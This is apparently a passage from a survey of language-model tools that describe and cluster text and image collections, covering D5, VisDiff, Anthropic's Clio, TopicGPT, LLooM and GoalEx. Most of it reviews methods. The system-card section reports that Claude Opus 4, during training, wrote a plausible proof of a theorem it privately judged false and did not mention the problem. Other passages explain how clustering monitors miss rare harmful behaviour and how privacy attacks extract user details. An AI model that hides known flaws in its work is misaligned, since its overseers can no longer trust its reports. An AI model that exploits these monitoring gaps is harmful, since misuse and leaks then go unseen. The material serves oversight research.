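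The judge's validity score was higher than the human one for all 13 hypotheses, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.12. For example, the judge's score for "Uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling", which described a cluster of poems, was 0.45, while the human score was 0.09. The gap probably comes partly from scoring hypotheses on the same half of the data used to generate them, partly from choosing the more promising ones, and partly from the judge's mistakes. The two scores still ranked the hypotheses similarly (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the judge was more useful for ranking differences than for measuring them.

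A hypothesis can also have high validity because it names the collection. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, one hypothesis was "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this can be true only of reviews of American Airlines, even if the other airline's staff are just as unfriendly and unhelpful.

### What stating a goal changes

The prompt for D5's describer includes where the two collections came from, who is asking and what that person wants to understand. Zhong and colleagues built two sets of problems to measure the effect of including this information.

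The first, SynD5, has 300 artificial problems. In a typical problem, every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French, while 60% to 100% of the texts in A are about sports and the same share of B is about art. The goal is to find how the topics differ, so the correct answer is "is sports-related". "Is in English" counts as wrong, although it separates the collections perfectly.

With GPT-4 as describer and a judge to rank the hypotheses, D5 solved 27% of the problems when given the goal and 15% when not. Without the judge, it solved 8% and 5%. Also counting answers that were similar to the correct one raised the scores with the judge to 53% and 43%. In a version of the problem set built from *New York Times* articles, the goal raised accuracy from 28% to 55%. Part of this gain follows from the scoring rule, because a system that isn't given the goal has no basis for choosing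 which of two true differences the researchers want.

The second set, OpenD5, contains 675 real problems and 4.4 million texts, including airline reviews, rap lyrics and political speeches. 131 of the problems concern machine learning, such as comparing the outputs of two language models. The problems have no known right answers, so the researchers rated a sample of GPT-3's hypotheses themselves. For each of 100 problems, they took two hypotheses that GPT-3 wrote when given the goal and two that it wrote without the goal. Three researchers rated each hypothesis from 0 to 2 on three criteria, without knowing whether GPT-3 had been given the goal.

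| Criterion | Question | Example rated 0 | Example rated 2 | Average without goal | Average with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it bear on the goal? | Convincing essays "argue for abortion", when the goal is to study writing style | They "write in first person" | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Novelty | Would it be hard to think of in five minutes without the data? | Bad airline reviews "contain more negative language" | They "mention a language barrier with the crew members" | 0.97 | 1.24 |
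| Significance | Would the user benefit from knowing it? | Bad product reviews accuse the team of "pushing out a bad product" | They say "the wrench is missing" | 1.05 | 1.56 |

The goal improved all three averages, but the raters judged raw proposals and assumed each was true, so a striking false claim could get full marks. The raters also agreed least about novelty (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When crowdworkers rated relevance instead, the goal raised the average only from 1.44 to 1.56, and their ratings barely correlated with the researchers' (0.10).

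The novelty question is about what a person could guess without the data, so it doesn't test for the describer's prior. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any of the raters had read, and might well have suggested a language barrier with the crew from the goal alone.

### What a goal can hide

A goal helps to remove findings that are valid but useless, such as that news from 2008 "contains news from 2008".

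The drawback is that the user has to decide in advance what matters. If graders really did give higher marks to the essays in the table that argued for abortion, a school would probably care more about that than about the use of the first person. Yet this finding gets a relevance score of 0 because the goal was to study style. Similarly, a company that asks how its new chatbot's tone has changed might learn about the compliments but not the invented book titles.

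The higher novelty scores are some evidence against this worry, because they suggest that a goal doesn't make the typical hypothesis more obvious. But an average score doesn't measure the range of differences the system covers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not reward diversity. D5 also sometimes reports the same finding twice in different words, such as staff being "rude and unprofessional" and staff being "rude and unhelpful".

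A goal also gives the describer more to guess from. Three of the 13 findings that passed the human check were that news headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more than those from 2019, that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more than men's, and that reviews of the low-price airline complain more about legroom. Anyone who knew what the collections were could have guessed these without reading the texts. For this search, the researchers also gave the describer example hypotheses for every OpenD5 problem. They had selected these from GPT-3's suggestions, but made sure that the findings they reported were different from the examples.

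One of the 13 would have been harder to guess. D5 compared the mistakes of two language models, Curie and Tk-Instruct, on a task of deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. The undermining statements that only Curie misjudged were more likely to use "positive or uplifting" language (a validity of 0.12). Zhong and colleagues suggest that Curie may have taken "undermining" to mean "negative in tone", but D5 did not test that explanation.

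Describers and people also produce different hypotheses. In a small preliminary trial on pairs of text clusters, people wrote two to four valid hypotheses per pair and GPT-3 wrote four to six, about a third of which were variations on others. In around a third of cases, people found a difference that GPT-3 missed.

### Images and newer systems

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the same two stages to images. In their system, VisDiff, one model writes a caption for each of 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences from the captions. CLIP, the image-and-text model that Domino uses, then scores every image in both sets against each proposal, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well their scores separate the sets. On the hardest 50 of 187 test pairs, the top-ranked proposal was right 61% of the time,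 and one of the top five was right 80% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the descriptions behind 150 of the 187 pairs, including all the hardest ones, so it could readily put these differences into words. When VisDiff compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it described version 2's images as having more vivid colours, which measurements of colour saturation confirmed, and as having borders or frames more often, which nobody had documented before.

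In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray collections with known differences, and its first answer was right for only 2% of the pairs. When they replaced its captioning model with one trained on X-rays, the right difference appeared in its list of answers for 78% of the pairs but came first for only 10%. They then replaced CLIP, which ranks the answers, with a medical version. The right difference now came first for 29% of the pairs and still appeared in the list for 78%, so the describer had been proposing the right answer and the general-purpose CLIP had been ranking it too low. After further changes, such as showing the describer the images themselves and letting it revise its hypotheses, the final system's first answer was right for 47% of the pairs.

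The separate checking stage still helps in recent work. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) adapts VisDiff to cut-outs of individual objects in driving scenes. Its two-stage version scored higher than a single-stage version on all three test sets, for example, 0.73 versus 0.64 on images from the web.

Newer systems for text use the same design to compare models. Pope and colleagues apply it to a model and a modified copy, and Kempf and colleagues to two versions of Google's Gemini, with no stated goal. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), places VisDiff alongside VibeCheck, which looks for differences in style between chatbots.

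*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the first stage by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can name. Features that are more active on one collection than on the other become the candidate differences, and a judge then checks how often each one appears. For comparison, the researchers also built a version with an ordinary describer. They instructed it not to mention the models' names, which guards against the mistake D5 made with American Airlines.

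## Clustering real conversations: Anthropic's Clio

D3 and D5 need two collections to compare. A company studying its chatbot's conversations may have only one, of millions of private exchanges that its staff should not read. Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, clusters such a collection and has a language model describe each cluster. In ordinary research use, analysts see only the descriptions. Anthropic still uses the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and has begun to run it for outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026).

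### From conversations to a map

Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code can count the turns, but most facets are answers from Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, to questions about the conversation. These facets include the user's overall request, the language, and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Free-text answers can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names and other proper nouns.

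An embedding model converts each request summary into 768 numbers, and k-means clusters the results. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations don't form clearly separate groups, but that k-means still worked "surprisingly well" at finding neighbourhoods of similar conversations. The number of clusters depends on the size of the collection and can reach many thousands. They don't publish the exact numbers, because anyone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated abuse could occur without forming its own cluster.

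For each cluster, the describer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 outside it that are closest to its centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

Nobody can browse thousands of titles, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats these steps until the top level is small enough. The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor from each level to the next:

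factor = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here n_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, n_top the number of categories at the top, and L the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Tamkin and colleagues show the result on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. One user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model.

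| Level | Title |
|---|---|
| Bottom | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation |
| Middle | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models |
| Top | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |

The top category also contains a conversation about which concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Titles at that level reveal almost nothing about what the conversations contain, so an analyst who wants to find something unexpected has to look at lower-level clusters. Clio draws the clusters on a two-dimensional map, where analysts can zoom in or colour them by another facet, such as how often Claude refused.

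Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Of this, $45.00 pays for Haiku to read the conversations, $3.75 for the cluster descriptions and $0.06 for the hierarchy. An analyst who asks a new question about every conversation therefore has to pay most of the cost again.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Haiku leaves private details out of the summaries, and Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The describer is also told to leave out private details, and another model then reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found information that could identify a person, small group or organisation in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none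 of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

### What the reconstruction test measured

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues wrote a list of 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude generated narrower topics within each and then 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the list. The researchers then gave it the 20 topics, and it assigned each cluster to one. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the quality of the conversations it wrote and its processing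 of them.

Clio had the list of correct topics for the last step, so the test measured how well it sorts conversations into known categories. An unknown behaviour would not be on such a list, and its conversations would go to whichever topic fitted best. The topics also averaged 974 conversations each, whereas a behaviour nobody has noticed may occur in only a handful. Claude wrote the conversations from the topics, so they were about things that Claude readily puts into words.

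The researchers also ran Clio on the same data without the list and compared the categories by eye. Most of its top categories were sensible. For example, it put the largest share of conversations about cheating at school under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a label that wouldn't lead someone looking for geopolitics to them.

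People also checked the individual steps on real conversations. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Anything missing from a summary cannot influence the clusters. Across 183 clusters, about 97% of the titles were accurate. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, though many of these were borderline cases. These figures are good evidence that a title fits its cluster, but they don't show whether some patterns never formed a cluster.

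### Misuse that single conversations hide

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without its usual minimum cluster sizes or final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and broke no rule, so a monitor that checked one conversation at a time would have flagged none of them. The cluster was suspicious because it was large and repetitive. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and banned them. Clio also grouped accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt to start sexual role-play, and helped identify others that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, people reviewed the evidence before acting, because an innocent user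 can end up in a suspicious cluster.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks unexpected uses of Claude are more likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't name any harm that was new to them. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to politics or voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

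The clearest surprises were errors by Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Using 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared the share of each cluster that the classifiers had flagged with the average concern score that Claude had given it. The two measures generally rose together (a correlation of 0.71), so the researchers looked at clusters where they diverged. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain personal details. They had missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

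These clusters are slices, like those that Domino finds for image classifiers. Probably no one would have written a test for Dungeons & Dragons beforehand. The comparison is weak because the researchers treated Claude's concern score as the truth. Claude's ranking of 200 conversations agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison can't reveal errors that Claude and a classifier share.

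### From what users ask to how Claude answers

Most of Clio's findings are about users. For instance, over 10% of conversations were about building web and mobile applications, and people writing in Japanese or Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elderly care. The clusters came from summaries of what users wanted, so they would barely change if a new version of Claude began to compliment everyone who asked a question.

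Clio can study the model's behaviour if the facet question asks about the model. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) asked which values Claude's replies express. They defined a value as a consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency".

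"Values in the Wild" started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended mainly on interpretation rather than fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values in each reply, which produced 3,307 different labels. Clustering grouped these into 266 categories, then 26, then 5, and people edited the category names. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time.

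The most common values were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so these results mostly match what it intended. They may also partly reflect what the describer expected to find. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, and that it could often recognise the assistant in the conversations as Claude even though the prompt didn't mention it. The 98.8% doesn't rule out this bias, because "helpfulness" is a fair description of almost any useful reply.

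It was more informative to ask where a value appears more often than its overall frequency would predict. For each combination of a value and a task, Huang and colleagues calculated

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

O is how often the value and the task occur together, and E is how often they would if they were unrelated. The value's and the task's shares of the whole table are p and q. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 conversations express "healthy boundaries" (p = 0.02) and 500 are about relationships (q = 0.05). Chance alone would produce E = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 conversations with both. If there are 60, then r = 50/√(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 16. For a single comparison, an r of about 2 would usually count as significant. The researchers required 4.33 because they tested so many combinations.

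"Healthy boundaries" was one of the values most strongly tied to relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was associated with controversial historical events (r = 24.55). Claude also often repeated the user's own values, doing so in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported a value the user had expressed and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery, since a label such as "authenticity" on both sides of a conversation is consistent with either.

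The least expected labels were rare, such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Most occurred in about 0.01% of conversations, or around 30 of the 308,210. They pointed to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which the researchers passed on to Anthropic's safety teams. The researchers could see these labels because they counted every label separately before merging any into broader categories.

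### When the question creates the finding

Questions about a model's behaviour are harder to answer reliably than questions about topics. Anthropic learned this when three outside groups (labs at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each used the renamed Clio to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Oxford group asked about both sides of the conversation, and its early results showed that people pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric.

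Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. If asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. If asked to criticise Claude's behaviour, it will find a fault in every conversation. Clustering then groups these small or imaginary faults into categories that look like common problems. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

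The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. In Clio's instructions, titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", and Claude is inclined to name a problem when asked to look for one. Agreement with the user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". These are familiar criticisms of chatbots, and a describer could produce them without reading the conversations. The 2024 accuracy figures don't measure this problem, because the reviewers in that study checked facets about topics, not facets that judge a model's behaviour.

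Privacy makes such mistakes harder to catch, since nobody can open a cluster and read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. It removed all the clusters for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made the descriptions misleading.

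Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data give different clusters. Anthropic advises using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using the clusters only to see what each category contains.

### How rare behaviour disappears

Suppose that Claude gives a dangerous drug dose in 10 of 100,000 conversations. The clusters contain 100 conversations on average, and Clio discards any with fewer than 25. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not publish its minimum sizes.) What happens depends on where the ten conversations go:

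- If they form a cluster of their own, it is below the minimum and Clio discards it. In the data released in 2026, Anthropic merged some undersized clusters with others, in which case the title has to cover both.
- If they all fall in one cluster of 100 conversations about medicines, the describer reads 50 summaries and sees about five of the ten. Its instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the statements, so it will probably write something like "answer questions about medication".
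- If they are spread over ten clusters, each of those clusters contains one, and the describer has only an even chance of seeing it.

Averages have the same effect. Suppose the ten conversations in the medicine cluster get a concern score of 5 and the other 90 get a 1. The cluster's average is (10 × 5 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.4. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with an average below 1.75 out of their chart of classifier errors to make the chart easier to read. This cluster would need 19 conversations with a score of 5 to appear.

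A sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 with dangerous doses, enough for a cluster of their own, but they would form one only if their summaries had something in common. A summary of the user's request would mention the question about a painkiller but not the wrong answer, so more data would not help in this case. Safety staff can drop the minimum cluster size, but they still rely on summaries, samples and averages.

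### Attacks on the privacy protections

Clusters also have to be large to protect privacy, and recent work suggests that Clio's other protections are not enough on their own. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When cluster summaries quoted from conversations, which Clio's are not meant to do, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings exposed at least one. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and automatic redaction stopped all the leaks, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of Clio with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Under this guarantee, adding or removing any one conversation can multiply the probability of a given output by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance. The system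 adds random noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords from a list of about 200. The describer is given only each cluster's most frequent keywords, so it cannot describe a behaviour that no keyword on the list covers.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*, adding conversations designed to make it reveal details of another user's conversation. The targets were synthetic medical conversations, and the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the person's disease in 39% of cases in a collection of about 1,000 conversations, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. In a collection of 100,000, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease with certainty in 2% of cases. Anthropic had hired privacy specialists at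 Imperial College London to audit the clusters released in 2026, and they failed to identify any user in two weeks. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know when a study was sampling or what the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know, and that the audit did not cover them as attackers. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies, which will also hide more of the rare behaviour.

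### Transcript review in system cards

Anthropic also examines transcripts from training and early use when it assesses a new model, and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with each major release. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has sections on the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and capability tests, and on automated monitoring of early use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists automated monitoring of internal use and a review of training data among the main evidence about the model's behaviour.

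Some of the behaviour in these cards would have been hard to anticipate in a test. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, during training, the model was given a theorem to prove and concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem was false. It then wrote a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. The Opus 4.8 card describes that model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, which appears to have modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic considers this a trend worth watching.

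The section titles and summaries of these cards mention review and monitoring but not clustering, so neither finding is evidence for clustering as a method of discovery. The card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, does describe uses of clustering, according to a summary on Hugo Bowne's website. Anthropic used Clio to find groups of real conversations in which earlier models had expressed positive, neutral or negative emotion, and based simulated conversations on them. It also used clusters of real use to inform 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences. In both cases, clustering made the tests resemble real use, and the findings came from the tests.

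In one experiment described in the cards, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk with almost no instructions. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, and most then moved on to mutual gratitude, spiritual language and strings of emoji. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times each. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" state and says that it was unexpected and that nobody had trained the model for it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some in which the model had a harmful task to carry out. The behaviour was so common in the open-ended conversations that anyone reading a few of them would have noticed it.

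## Letting a language model propose the categories: LLooM, TopicGPT and Gemini transcripts

Clio forms its clusters from embeddings and names them afterwards. In other systems, a language model reads some of the texts and proposes the categories in words, and a judge then checks the texts against those categories. Many of these systems grew out of topic models, which researchers have long used to survey collections of text too large to read.

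### From word lists to sentences

The classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities for words:

P(word in a document) = Σₜ (share of topic t in the document) × (probability of the word in topic t)

LDA looks for the shares and probabilities that best explain which words occur together. It ignores word order and doesn't name its topics, so an analyst has to guess what each topic is about from its most probable words. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how this goes wrong. LDA assigned an encyclopedia article about a classical music festival in Chicago to the topic "city, building, area, new, park", and a bill on vocational education to "program, grants, grant, programs, state".

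BERTopic, a newer package, clusters embeddings instead of counting words, but it still labels each cluster with a list of keywords. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) ran it on social media posts about feminism, and one topic was "women, power, female". That label doesn't show whether the posts admire powerful women or attack them. Keyword lists are even less suited to chatbot behaviour, because a habit such as complimenting the user can occur on any subject and be worded in many ways.

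### TopicGPT

TopicGPT, by Pham and colleagues, replaced the word lists with a label and a one-sentence description, such as "Trade: Mentions the exchange of capital, goods, and services". *Prompting Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (2023) made a similar change at about the same time. In TopicGPT, GPT-4 reads one document at a time along with the current list of topics, which starts with two examples written by people. If a topic on the list fits the document, GPT-4 chooses it. Otherwise it adds a new one.

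TopicGPT then uses embeddings to find pairs of similar topics, has GPT-4 merge the near-duplicates, and drops topics that came up too rarely. Finally, a cheaper model assigns documents to the remaining topics and supports each assignment with a quotation from the text.

Pham and colleagues compared these assignments with categories that people had given to the same documents. Precision, P, is the share of documents in a topic that belong to the matching human category. Recall, R, is the share of that category that the topic contains. A common way to combine them is

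F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A topic that contains half of all the music articles and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. On a closely related measure, TopicGPT scored 0.74 for Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for LDA and 0.58 for BERTopic. For summaries of bills from the US Congress, the three methods scored 0.57, 0.52 and 0.39 respectively.

Much of the improvement in the topics themselves came from shortening TopicGPT's list. Three annotators matched the topics for the bills to the human categories and counted those that were too broad, too narrow, repeated or missing. When both systems had 79 topics, the share of these mismatches was 70% for TopicGPT and 80% for LDA. TopicGPT's share fell to 32% after it reduced its list to 24 topics.

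But tidying also removed a correct topic, "Culture", which applied to only 23 of the 32,661 bills. GPT-4 built the list from a sample of 1,000 bills, which would contain fewer than one of those 23 on average. TopicGPT dropped any topic that came up fewer than ten times, so "Culture" was unlikely to be kept. Pham and colleagues advise users to try several thresholds, but an analyst looking for something unexpected can't easily tell which rare topics are worth keeping.

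The list of topics also depends on details unrelated to the documents' content. GPT-4 produced 79 topics from one sample, but 118 when it read the same sample in a different order and 123 when it was given three more example topics. The assignments still matched the human categories fairly well (0.55 and 0.50, compared with 0.57). That is reassuring for sorting bills by subject, but less so for treating each new topic as a discovery.

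### LLooM

Lam and colleagues wanted categories that say more than what a text is about. Their system, LLooM, works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** GPT-3.5 copies out quotations from each text and condenses them into two to four short points.
2. **Cluster.** LLooM separates the points from their texts, embeds them and clusters them with HDBSCAN. A text that makes three points can therefore contribute to three clusters.
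3. **Synthesise.** A describer, usually GPT-4, reads the points in each cluster and proposes patterns. Each has a short name and a question that defines it, such as "Does the text example criticize feminism?" The pattern doesn't have to fit the whole cluster.
4. **Score.** A judge answers the question for every text, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

Users can also supply a few words about what interests them, much like the goal in D5. Texts that fit none of the patterns, or only patterns so general that they fit at least half the collection, can go through the process again. This gives unusual texts another chance to be categorised, whereas TopicGPT drops rare topics. However, Lam and colleagues used only one pass when they compared LLooM with BERTopic on real collections, so those comparisons don't show how much repeating the process helps.

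In the posts about feminism, LLooM found attitudes and tones, such as "Devaluation of men" and "Expressing frustration", as well as subjects. It left 9.5% of the posts without a category, compared with 44.4% for BERTopic. But it missed half of BERTopic's topics, including unequal pay.

Lam and colleagues then measured how many human-labelled topics each method recovered. For the bills, LLooM found 74%, GPT-4 Turbo given all the documents in one prompt found 56%, and BERTopic found 29%. For Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 Turbo found 82% and LLooM found 81%. They suspect that GPT-4 had seen the Wikipedia articles together with their labels during training. If so, the Wikipedia score partly measures memorisation.

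In another test, GPT-4 wrote short texts about politics, each touching on one of 40 narrow subjects, such as health insurance. LLooM recovered 71% of these subjects and GPT-4 Turbo with a single prompt recovered 55%, although both recovered 98% of the ten broad themes. A single prompt therefore tends to find the broad categories but miss specific ones. These scores count only the known topics that a method finds, so they don't penalise it for proposing false or useless ones.

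Lam and colleagues looked for evidence of discovery by having two researchers use LLooM to reanalyse collections they had already published studies of. One had studied hostility between parties in 405 political Facebook posts. This researcher rated 18 of LLooM's 20 categories as helpful, compared with five of BERTopic's eight, and had not anticipated one called "Political Party Positions". That category was common in the most hostile posts, which led the researcher to notice a pattern of attacks on the other party's positions. Surprising someone who knows the data well is a stricter test than surprising a newcomer. But the researcher still had to read the posts to find the attacks, because the category's name gave no sign of them. The same researcher worried that having LLooM's categories at the start could influence later judgements.

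### Choosing sentences that cover the collection

A describer can propose many true categories that overlap or leave most texts out. In Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, the choice among them becomes a calculation. Their method, GoalEx, gives the describer some texts and a goal, such as "cluster the texts based on their emotions", and collects 30 to 50 candidate descriptions. A judge decides which descriptions fit each text. An optimiser then picks a fixed number of descriptions so that, as nearly as possible, exactly one fits each text. If m of the chosen descriptions fit a text, that text adds a penalty of

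- 1 if m = 0
- 0 if m = 1
- λ(m − 1) if m > 1

With λ = 0.5, a text that two descriptions fit costs half as much as one that none fits.

Suppose GoalEx can choose two descriptions for the eight chatbot replies in the earlier example. "Answers questions about food" and "answers questions about computers" each fit four replies and never overlap, so the total penalty is 0. If "compliments the user" replaces the food description, replies 1 and 2 have no description and reply 8 has two, for a penalty of 2.5. GoalEx would therefore discard the compliment description, even though the describer had proposed it. If the goal were instead to group replies by how they treat the user, the candidates might include "compliments the user" and "answers without comment", which together have a penalty of 0.

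Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,024 synthetic texts that varied in topic, language and style. When the goal was to group by language, GoalEx reached an F1 of 97%. A method that clustered embeddings made for the same goal reached 25%, no better than chance, because it kept grouping by topic. On style, GoalEx reached only 31%, or 45% with stronger models, where chance was 27%. Many chatbot habits are closer to style than to topic, so the style result matters more here than the language result.

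On 12 collections without known answers, people who saw a text and two of GoalEx's descriptions picked the right one 80% of the time, compared with 56% for LDA's word lists. But GoalEx's descriptions covered only 66% of the texts on average. Wang and colleagues argue that it may be better to leave a text out than to force it into an incoherent cluster. They also leave the discovery of small clusters to future work. Choosing a small cluster does little to reduce the penalty that the optimiser minimises. In a collection of 10,000 texts, a description that fits only five can reduce the penalty by at most 5.

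### Statistical models with sentences as parameters

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, built sentences into the statistical model itself. Their model gives each text x in a collection a probability

p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x))

Here φₖ(x) is 1 if sentence k is true of the text and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wₖ sets how much a true sentence raises or lowers the text's probability. In one of the paper's examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. A French text about sports then totals 3 and an English text about cooking totals −5, so the French text is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable. Depending on how the weights are allowed to vary, the same formula can describe clusters, trends over time or differences between two classes.

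Good sentences are hard to find because a computer can't adjust a sentence in small steps as it can a number. The method therefore starts with a direction in the embedding space in place of each sentence, and adjusts the direction until it fits the data. It then sorts a sample of texts along that direction, and a describer proposes sentences that say what the texts towards one end have in common. The method keeps the candidates that agree best with the direction, and repeatedly replaces the least useful sentence in the model.

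On five collections with known topics, this gave an average F1 of 0.64, about the same as GoalEx (0.62). Asking a language model to read samples and list categories, without fitting, gave 0.27. A describer's first suggestions may therefore divide a collection badly even when they sound sensible.

Zhong and colleagues also compared Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus, which had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. Llama did better on open-ended or thought-provoking questions and worse on questions that were technical or contained code. The website's staff had already found the same by hand, which supports the result but means it wasn't new. The sentences describe the users' questions, so they show where people preferred Llama but not what Llama did differently.

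### Features of Gemini transcripts

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind applied a simpler procedure, LLM-driven feature discovery, to 100,000 chat transcripts of the company's Gemini models. The team divided each transcript into the user's turns, the model's "thoughts" (the reasoning it writes before replying) and its responses. A language model read one piece at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable features, such as "uses bullet points". The team embedded the features and clustered them separately for user turns, thoughts and responses. Another language model then read 100 random features from each cluster and named the cluster in about five words.

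At 10 to 20 features per piece, the describer would have written several million features in total. The team reports 20,000 user, thought and response features, presumably because it counted each cluster as one feature.

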